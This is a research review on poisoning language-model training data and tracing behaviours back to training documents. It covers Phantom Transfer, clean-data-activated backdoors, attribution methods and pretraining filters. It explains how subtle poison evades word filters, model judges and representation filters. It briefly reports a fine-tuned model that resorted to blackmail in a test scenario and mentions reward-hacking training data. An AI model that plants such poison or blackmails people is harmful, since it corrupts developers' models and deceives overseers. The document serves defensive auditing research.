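In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher language model answer prompts from the Alpaca instruction set under a hidden instruction to favour one of four entities: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher also had to be brief, which left little room for opinions. One answer in the pro-UK set only converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

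The researchers then deleted every sample that matched any of about 100 text patterns associated with the entity. They ran a second language model on each remaining sample three times and deleted the sample if any run found positive sentiment towards the entity. The remaining data looked like an attempt to make a model concise.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on these sets and asked each model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean, concise answers almost never named the entity. Nearly every poisoned model named it much more often, even when the teacher and student models came from different companies. The preference may therefore be transmitted through patterns of wording and framing that many models associate with the entity.

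### Eleven defences

One of the 11 defences was a control that deleted 10% of the samples at random. Five others inspected or rewrote the text: two word-frequency filters, two language-model judges and a model that paraphrased every answer. One filter and one judge were "oracle" versions, given information no real defender would have. The oracle judge received a description of the attack, the name of the entity and examples of what to look for.

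The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so a flag was almost no evidence that a sample was poisoned. Both basic tools caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset with the inserted word "BadMagick", so a general fault in the tools doesn't explain the failure.

The remaining five defences were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, isolation forest and a trained classifier. An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts through the data can separate from the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target entity after training on the defended data, and includes three of the other defences for comparison.

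| Defence | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Oracle judge | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Paraphrasing | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Oracle classifier | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

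Each rate is based on 50 questions, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest did no better overall than random deletion. Activation clustering gave lower rates for all four entities, by 10 points on average, which could be a small real effect or noise. Paraphrasing lowered the rate most for Reagan and Stalin, but the UK rate rose from 36% to 52%.

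Draganov and colleagues built the oracle classifier by training a small language model on labelled samples from the clean set and the four poisoned sets. It correctly identified the source set of a new sample about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So even with labelled training data, the classifier could detect little in any one sample to show which set it came from.

Many samples together carry much more information than one. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on all five sets and is applied to 1,000 samples from one of them. It would identify the right set about 300 times. Guessing would do so about 200 times with a standard deviation of 13, so the difference is about eight standard deviations. An auditor with such a classifier could be almost certain that the dataset was poisoned but still not know which samples to delete.

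### How fair the test was to the filters

The four representation filters had little chance of working in this experiment. Draganov and colleagues ran them on embeddings from all-MPNet-v2, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors and had never been trained on the poison. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on training to strengthen whatever distinguishes poisoned samples. Embeddings from an unrelated model are closer to the raw images on which Tran and colleagues' filter failed. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4.1 Mini's activations, but Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 are open models, so the filters could have used their activations.

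The amount of poison was an even bigger obstacle, because by default every sample in these datasets was poisoned. The filters look for a group that stands apart from the clean data, but these datasets had no clean data. If a filter deletes 15% of such a dataset, the remaining 85% is still entirely poisoned.

The attack is still realistic, because a developer who trains a model on answers from a single teacher would have such a dataset. That developer needs to know whether the dataset as a whole differs from a clean one, which none of the four filters can determine by comparing the samples with one another. Their failure here shows only that deleting the most unusual-looking text doesn't remove the preference.

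The backdoor version of Phantom Transfer would have been a better test because half of its 50,000 samples were clean. For the other half, Gemma-3 rephrased the prompts under a pro-Reagan instruction and answered them under a pro-Catholic one. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, although no fixed trigger word appeared in the training data. Neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing stopped this attack. Running SPECTRE on the activations of a trained Gemma-3 model would show whether the model separates the clean and poisoned samples internally, though spectral scores have difficulty when exactly half the samples are poisoned.

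Without a trigger, poisoning a small share of the data may not work. In one ablation, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the share of poisoned samples mattered rather than the number. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that about 250 documents suffice at any scale. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text doesn't contradict a backdoor that only a rare word sets off, whereas each clean answer gives the model an example without the preference.

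The samples that express the preference most openly weren't necessarily the most effective either. Draganov and colleagues also generated answers by pushing the teacher's activations towards the entity, and left the resulting open praise in the data. In most settings, students trained on these answers named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. A judge that searches for visible signs of a trait may therefore delete samples that contributed little to it.

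### Finding the trait with GradDiff

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested attribution on the poisoned and clean Phantom Transfer data in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). They note that a language-model judge can work well when the documents plainly show a behaviour, and they wanted a controlled case where the signal was subtle and spread across the dataset.

The figures here are second-hand, taken from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of the post. According to Barlark, the researchers used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student, and 4,000 poisoned responses, each with a clean twin. This setup makes the task easier than the cross-company transfers in the original paper.

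GradDiff is an unsupervised method that tries to identify the trait without knowing the entity. Its name suggests that it compares gradients on the poisoned and clean data, while ActDiff, the method it was compared with, compares activations. GradDiff outputs labels for a model's internal features. Barlark reports that the labels for the four datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. ActDiff's labels were less clearly related to the entities.

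If the methods work as their names suggest, the result has a plausible explanation. Activations reflect what a model represents while it reads a text, which for most of these answers is the subject of the question. Gradients reflect how training on the text would change the model. When gradients are averaged over thousands of answers about geography and cooking, the effects of the different subjects should cancel out, while a slight push towards devotional language repeated across the answers should remain.

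The label "British spelling" also shows that the UK poison left a visible trace. Draganov and colleagues' oracle judge picked out similar signs, such as an answer that listed "bin liners" for a party. But deleting the samples it flagged only lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's mention rate for the UK from 36% to 32%.

### Choosing which samples to replace

Once the trait is known, attribution can use it as a query. Rosser and colleagues used MAGIC, a metagradient method that differentiates through the whole training run. *MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly optimal estimates for large non-convex models, for which older methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the true values.

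Its relation to TracIn is easiest to see for plain gradient descent. Let T be the last training step. With the notation used for TracIn, the score is

M(zᵢ, q) = −Σₜ (ηₜ/b) g(zᵢ; θₜ₋₁) · ∂L(q; θ_T)/∂θₜ × (−1)

The two minus signs cancel, so a positive score means giving the sample more weight would lower the query's final loss. TracIn uses the query's gradient at each step, so it measures how much that step immediately lowered the query's loss. MAGIC uses the derivative of the query's loss at the end of training, so it includes how later steps amplified or undid the change.

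The calculation gives the exact first-order effect along one training run, according to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), but the numbers overflow across thousands of pretraining steps. The calculation works backwards through training and multiplies the derivative by a new matrix at each step. If every step enlarged it by 1%, 10,000 steps would enlarge it about 10⁴³ times, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold. Fine-tuning on a small dataset avoids much of this problem because it takes fewer steps. With Draganov and colleagues' batch size of 66 and two passes through the data, 4,000 samples take about 120 steps.

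Rosser and colleagues also developed SwapMagic, which chooses poisoned documents to replace with their clean twins. To first order, replacing zᵢ with its twin zᵢ′ changes the query's loss by M(zᵢ, q) − M(zᵢ′, q), so the choice of swaps should depend on both documents. The table gives Barlark's figures for how often the student mentioned the entity. The undefended poisoned model did so 63% of the time.

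| How the documents were chosen | 1% of the poisoned set replaced with clean twins | 50% of the clean set replaced with poisoned twins |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |

Replacing the 40 documents (1 per cent of 4,000) that SwapMagic chose halved the mention rate. Replacing 40 chosen by the judge lowered it by nine points, and replacing 40 chosen at random lowered it by two. The trait was therefore spread across the dataset much less evenly than the random result suggests. This also makes it harder to excuse the representation filters on the grounds that the whole dataset was poisoned, because deleting a small part might have worked if they had found the right part.

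These 40 documents may contain more of the trait than the others, or they may just be the ones to which this training run was most sensitive, because MAGIC follows a single run with its own starting point and sample order. Retraining with the same replacements but a different sample order would help distinguish the two explanations.

The last column shows how strongly the effect depends on the combination of documents. The full set of poisoned documents produced a 63% mention rate, but a random half produced no mentions. If each document added a fixed amount, a random half would have produced about 31%. Yet SwapMagic found a half that worked slightly better than the full set. MAGIC did poorly in this direction, probably because it scored only the clean documents in the run, so its scores didn't account for the effects of their poisoned twins.

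Swapping generally worked better than deletion, even for documents chosen at random, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. A real auditor would have no clean twins to swap in, but could ask a trusted model to answer the same prompts again. Those answers would also differ in style and quality, and this experiment doesn't show how well they would work.

### Clean data that activates a backdoor

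In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can turn nearly harmless poison into a working backdoor.

In their main experiment, the researchers had Qwen3-8B continue lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer only in German. The prompts came from a user called Michael, and the answers contained only numbers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

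Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture used produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were clean, 59% when 30% were poisoned, and zero again when all were poisoned.

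The effect also appeared without a teacher model:

- Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael answered with obsolete nineteenth-century bird names. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 modern bird names given to other users, this rose to 72%, although the researchers found their automated judge lenient.
- Another dataset contained answers that exploited a grading rule instead of doing the task well, under a system prompt that asked for this. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Both training results use each run's highest rate.
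- In a small digit classifier, the poison consisted of 500 digits from 0 to 4, with a white patch and the label 7. The patch made the network read 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

The digit result is narrower than the others because the patch almost always worked on digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. The clean data only extended that backdoor to classes the attacker had never poisoned.

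The clean data has to resemble the poison, though not always closely. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers disappeared. In the experiment on grading rules, however, the misalignment rate still rose to 9.7% with Alpaca.

### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Every poisoned list contains two features, the number task and the name Michael, so the poison alone can't show which one goes with German. Clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation.

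Let u be the strength with which the student associates the trait with the task, and v the strength with which it associates the trait with the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, an objective that leads to their result is

n_p(1 − u − v)² + q·n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v²

The first term is small when u and v together explain the trait in the poisoned data. The second penalises an association with the task when clean samples contradict it. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean task is. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature of each sample than the name.

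Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives

n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q·n_c)u = c·v

and solving for v gives their formula for how much of the trait appears in a chat prompt that contains the trigger but not the task:

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The next table uses their illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Association with the task, u | Association with the trigger, v |
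|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

A student trained only on poison links the trait almost entirely to writing lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't show when the student answers an ordinary question. Adding more poison hardly changes this, but adding clean lists links the trait to the name instead.

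The account also fits an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the samples. The German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. But Gemma-3-4b learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, which the formula rules out. The formula also doesn't explain why replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent stopped the German answers.

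Phantom Transfer behaves differently without a trigger because the model has no second feature to associate with the preference, so clean answers only weaken it. Clean twins are also safer than other clean data. A twin keeps its prompt, including any trigger, so it would show the model the trigger without the trait. Clean answers to other prompts would lack the trigger and could strengthen the backdoor.

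### Which samples are responsible?

In the last row of the table, v is 0.76. Deleting all the poisoned samples would lower it to zero, and deleting all the clean ones would lower it to 0.03. By this test, the poison accounts for 0.76 and the clean data for 0.73, which together are nearly twice the actual effect. The redundant backdoors in earlier tests had the opposite problem, because each sample's contribution looked close to zero.

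Individual influence can favour either group. Differentiating the formula shows that one more clean sample raises v by

q·n_p² / (a + q·n_c)²

times as much as one more poisoned sample. With 5,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples, this ratio is about 23. An accurate attribution method would therefore rank the clean samples first. Scored against the list of planted samples, its AUPRC would be about 0.64, below the 0.83 of a random ranking, although it had measured influence correctly. With 100,000 clean samples the order reverses, and each poisoned sample has about 400 times the influence of a clean one.

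Nobody has run attribution methods on this data, so the calculation is only as reliable as the regression model. Still, it gives a reason to distrust the usual benchmark when samples depend on one another. The pairwise terms in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* could in principle capture cases where a poisoned and a clean sample have more effect together than separately.

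Filters that judge each sample by itself have a simpler problem. Any single list of numbers written for Michael or Alice is harmless by any reasonable standard. Even an auditor who trained a test model on all of Michael's lists would find no German, and might approve them for a larger mixture that creates the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues warn that an auditor can't always judge whether part of a training set is safe without the rest.

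Removing only some of the poisoned samples may not be enough. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B started to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, so a filter would have to catch around 90% of the original 5,000. A filter with 77% recall, which was enough to stop one of Tran and colleagues' image backdoors, would leave 1,150 poisoned lists. Removing the trigger is more promising because it doesn't require finding the poisoned samples. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising templates and tags that identify the source of each sample before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this.

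### The access that attribution needs

MAGIC differentiates through the actual training run, with all its data, so it can detect a clean-looking sample's contribution to a backdoor, which a judge that reads samples separately can't do. On Phantom Transfer, this approach also found a few dozen documents that mattered much more than those a judge chose.

Differentiating through a training run requires the full training set, the order of the samples, the optimiser settings and enough saved information to repeat the run. Outside auditors rarely have all of that. Investigators who do must still check numerically stabilised scores by retraining without the selected data, as *MathaMAGICal* notes. Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues found their methods slow and expensive, called Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, and got negative preliminary results in more realistic settings.

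The investigator also has to know what to ask about. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about their favourite things, a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation of the standard attack and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on the backdoored models, which showed the preference mainly when Reagan came up. GradDiff might use the training data to find what to ask about, but if it works by comparing datasets, the investigator would first need a clean dataset similar enough that the poison is the main difference.

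## What planted backdoors can tell an auditor about capabilities nobody planted

Suppose an auditor finds that a language model can answer expert questions about dangerous viruses and wants to know which training documents gave it that ability. The knowledge came from papers, textbooks and web pages that people wrote for ordinary reasons, not from anything an attacker planted. Much of the evidence about which tracing tools work comes from planted samples, so the auditor has to decide how far that evidence applies to this case.

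Backdoor filters are of little use here. They flag samples that stand apart from others or that the model learns unusually early. Virology papers may well form a cluster in the model's representations, but so may recipes and football reports, and the filters can't separate dangerous topics from harmless ones. Attribution is the more plausible tool because it doesn't require an attacker.

### How an ordinary capability differs from a backdoor

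A backdoor is hard to trigger but often easy to trace once someone has seen it. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test the case where an auditor has a model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. Trying candidate strings one at a time found it wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates.

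An auditor can ask a model virology questions without first finding a trigger. But the documents behind the answers also lack a shared trigger, which poisoned samples usually have, so an attribution method has to connect them to the query by their content.

The documents behind an unplanned capability also far outnumber those behind a planted backdoor. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built filters to keep hazardous biology out of a training set of 410 million web documents. Their broadest filter removed every document with at least two of 6,178 listed terms, or 8.42% of the set (about 35 million documents). A narrower version passed those documents to a trained classifier and removed only 0.94% of the set, or about 3.9 million. That is still more than 15,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Many of the 3.9 million presumably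 repeat one another, so deleting a few thousand might change nothing. Redundancy among poisoned examples similarly kept Khaddaj and colleagues' datamodels from detecting one backdoor.

Some skills depend on a combination of documents. Suppose a model can do a calculation only because it learned a method from one group of documents and a table of values from another. Deleting either group removes the skill, so an auditor who deleted only the first would see the skill disappear without learning that the second group also mattered. Most backdoor experiments avoid this problem because every poisoned sample contains both the trigger and the attacker's output. The backdoor that Clarke and colleagues strengthened by adding clean data is an exception.

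Nobody has a list of the training documents that caused an unplanted capability, so the auditor can't calculate precision or recall. Reading the top-ranked documents is a poor substitute because readers favour documents that look relevant, and documents that look irrelevant can contribute too.

### What remains after filtering

One way to measure how much benign documents contribute is to remove everything on a topic and train a new model. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the model rated each answer separately, accuracy fell from 36% without a filter to 24% with the broadest one, about the level of guessing. On four-way multiple choice, it fell from 43% to 35%, ten points above chance. Some of those ten points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge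 of biology.

The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a biology abstract and use it, so the models must have learned that ability from documents the filter let through.

Relevant fragments can also appear in unrelated documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from English pages that occasionally quoted French phrases. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The document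 filter had apparently left a lot of medical knowledge in documents it classed as non-medical. Attribution methods that score whole documents could overlook the same fragments.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar contribution from benign data in models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both kinds got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The models that had seen no viral proteins gained 36% as much as the others (95% confidence interval, 13% to 60%).

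Chess allows a cleaner test because software can identify every relevant example. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games. Removing every example of a reply to check therefore left most of the skill of choosing between legal replies intact.

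Marosi and Antal also measured what happens when a fraction f of a skill's examples remains. For models that have made the same general progress, the odds of a correct answer follow

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the examples and odds(0) to one trained on none. Suppose the first model is right 99% of the time, which means odds of 99, and the second is right 50% of the time, which means odds of 1.

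| Share of the skill's examples removed | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

An auditor who found and removed 90% of the examples would see accuracy fall by only seven points and might conclude that the examples hardly mattered. Without any fitting, the formula held for replies to check and for knowledge of capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Other skills followed the same general pattern, but the formula had to be fitted to them.

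Related data accounted for part of what remained. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training on positions in which a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution from the rest of the data fell by 63%. Removing randomly chosen groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%.

### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering can fail even when the relevant examples are easy to identify. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts answered by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when models outside the Gemini family answered the same prompts, so the traits seem to have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

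The team then selected 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce the doubt about the year, and replacing only those answers removed it. But deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail, with 540 prompts whose answers involved role play.

The 734 prompts would seem unimportant in a removal test but decisive in a replacement test. Both results make sense if milder signs of the trait in the other answers are enough to teach it when nothing contradicts them. Replacement removes one source of the trait and also adds examples without it. The team concludes that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few samples, but not those that any large enough part of the data would produce.

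Toxic language seems to have similarly diffuse sources. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked the training documents of a 160-million-parameter model by their estimated influence on toxic outputs. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%.

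These figures don't show whether the sources were diffuse or the ranking was poor. Scoring whole documents may have been part of the problem, because penalising about 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. But a penalty pushes the model away from those tokens, so it is a stronger intervention than deleting them.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative distinction that fits much of this evidence. Precise scientific knowledge may come from a small part of the training data, so filtering can remove it, whereas tendencies such as toxicity don't require precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. If this is right, an auditor has a better chance of tracing a specific fact about a virus than a general willingness to help with dangerous requests.

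### Does success on backdoors carry over?

The argument for relying on backdoor tests is that a gradient method scores a document the same way whether an attacker or a textbook author wrote it, and needs only a query to do so. Backdoors also look like an easy case, since a small number of very similar samples cause the behaviour. If a method can't find those samples, there is little reason to trust it with millions of varied documents.

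One objection is that the low-loss penalty, which makes gradient methods underrate well-learned samples, may occur only with backdoors. If so, a method could fail on backdoors and still work on ordinary text.

But the penalty also affects facts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, found about 90% of the correct documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. For EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions, the share fell from 70% to 45%.

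Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of a different loss, −log(p/(1 − p)). The factor 1 − p, which also causes the low-loss penalty for backdoors, shrinks the gradient almost to zero for the tokens the model predicts most confidently, even when those tokens state the fact in question. Averaging a document's score over many irrelevant tokens is another part of the problem. Switching to the second loss and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

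The new loss also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest number of deletions, it increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The weakness exposed by backdoor tests therefore also affected fact tracing, and a closely related correction helped there.

The same experiments also provide evidence against using backdoor scores to choose a method for other tasks. Hidden-state similarity had far outperformed gradient methods in Li and colleagues' five-trigger test, but it did poorly throughout on the invented facts, while plain keyword search did well.

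In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on natural text. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had a particular property, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highest. For facts, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both of the fact's entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare.

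Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong but got some others right, so accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. It still got most of the 660 right after their most obvious sources were removed from training, although the filter may have missed some sentences. For the 261 lost facts, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both entities, and 66% contained just one.

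Results for grammar varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the tested construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, but keyword search found them every time.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". To test this, researchers would have to retrain the model without such sentences. High influence scores aren't enough evidence, because recent studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that the scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

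A method that fails on a planted backdoor gives auditors good reason to distrust it until someone has found and fixed the cause. Success is much weaker evidence that the method can be trusted, since it may depend mostly on the trigger.

### Rare documents in a large corpus

Even a very accurate method can produce mostly false alarms when bad documents are rare. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones, and a method finds all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. That is about 100,000 false alarms, so precision is 250 / 100,250, or about 0.25%. At one minute per document, a person would need about 1,670 hours to read the flagged documents. For half of them to be bad, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 400,000.

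Even at an AUROC of 0.999, an average of about 100,000 clean documents would rank above each bad one.

The figure of 250 is realistic for a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues say earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that attackers control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that would be 100,000 bad documents, and the same method would have a precision of about 50%. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, precision falls as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be about 213 million documents if they were as long as those in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. Precision would then fall to about 0.12%.

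The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor may not stay constant in every setting, since according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the way poisoning scales depends on the regime. The count also comes from behaviours such as producing gibberish or switching language after a trigger, so we can't infer from it how many documents a model needs to learn virology.

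An auditor who knows which part of the corpus to search will get far fewer false alarms. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia, which earlier research had studied as a target for poisoning, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. If an auditor knew that all 250 bad documents were in Wikipedia, they would search 67,000 documents instead of 100 million, with about 67 false alarms and a precision of 79%. Most pretraining text comes from the wider web, where auditors can rarely narrow the search this way.

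A second check could have a similar effect. If it also caught every bad document and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the remaining clean ones, only about 100 false alarms would be left. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two methods that both respond to a document's subject would tend to flag the same clean documents.

For hazardous biology, the base rate is less of a problem. If 0.94% of documents are relevant, a method that finds them all with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of about 90%. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in their tests, but if the 0.94% is about right, only one in nine of the documents it removed from the corpus was relevant. That precision is acceptable for a developer who wants to prevent a capability, but a list of 35 million documents doesn't show an auditor where the capability came from.

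### What a removal test can certify

Without a list of true causes, an auditor's best evidence comes from retraining the model without the flagged documents. If the retrained model lacks the capability, deleting those documents was enough to remove it. This doesn't show that the auditor found every source or that every deleted document contributed. Deleting a tenth of the documents, or a different set, might have had the same effect.

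The auditor should also compare this result with the effect of deleting the same number of documents chosen at random, and the same number chosen by keyword search or a topic classifier. If a topic classifier does as well, attribution has added nothing. Each comparison needs several training runs to allow for random variation.

Such tests are expensive for large models. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract. Smaller models may sometimes be a reasonable substitute. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict, with small errors, how removing examples would delay the learning of skills in a 7-billion-parameter model. But in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing viral proteins significantly reduced accuracy on viral mutations only in the two largest models. Testing only the smaller ones would have wrongly suggested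 that the viral proteins didn't matter for this task.

An average score can also hide abilities the model keeps. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, predictions for retroviruses became much worse after filtering, while those for the family that includes influenza viruses hardly changed. An auditor should therefore report results for each part of a capability separately.

The result applies only to the model as trained, because further training can restore performance lost to filtering. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters after removing 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they returned the missing text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Maiwald and colleagues restored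 their largest protein model's performance for about $80 of computing time, although this required access to the removed data.

Auditors should also report every attribution method they tried. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could select the method that supports a preferred claim after other methods had produced different results.

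An auditor could honestly report, for example, that deleting a list of 40,000 documents lowered accuracy from 43% to 35% in three training runs, that deleting 40,000 random documents made no measurable difference, and that other sources probably remain. It would be wrong to call the listed documents "the source" of the capability.

### A fairer test

Existing experiments meet some of the requirements for a fair comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues gave every method the same access, but they tested only backdoors in small images. Sindlinger and colleagues used natural facts and checked by retraining that the removed sentences mattered, but they evaluated influence functions only on facts that the filtered model had lost. This leaves out the roughly 400 facts that survived filtering, which probably include those with the most diffuse sources.

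A better test could work as follows:

1. Build one training corpus with behaviours that range from concentrated to diffuse. It could include a backdoor, a preference without a trigger like those in Phantom Transfer, and invented facts stated in 1, 50 or 1,000 documents. It should also include a skill that requires two kinds of document and a natural subject such as Rust, which software can recognise by its syntax.
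2. Retrain without each group of known sources to measure its effect. Keep the behaviours that survive, because they are the hard cases.
3. Run all the tools without a query, then run them again with the same query. A filter could use the query by ranking samples according to how close they are to it in the filter's own measurements.
4. Let developers tune their tools on some kinds of attack and trait, then test them on others. Include a corpus without planted samples to count false alarms.
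5. Allow every tool to delete the same amount of text, retrain several times and compare the results with random deletion and keyword search. For fine-tuning data, repeat the test with replacement answers.

AUPRC would still be a useful score for the backdoor. For the diffuse behaviours, where the list of sources is incomplete, the better measure is how much of the capability disappears when a given amount of text is deleted. If the same tools performed best on the backdoor, the 1,000-document facts and Rust, auditors could use backdoor scores to choose a method for natural capabilities. But hidden-state similarity performed poorly on invented facts, which suggests that the ranking would change between tests.
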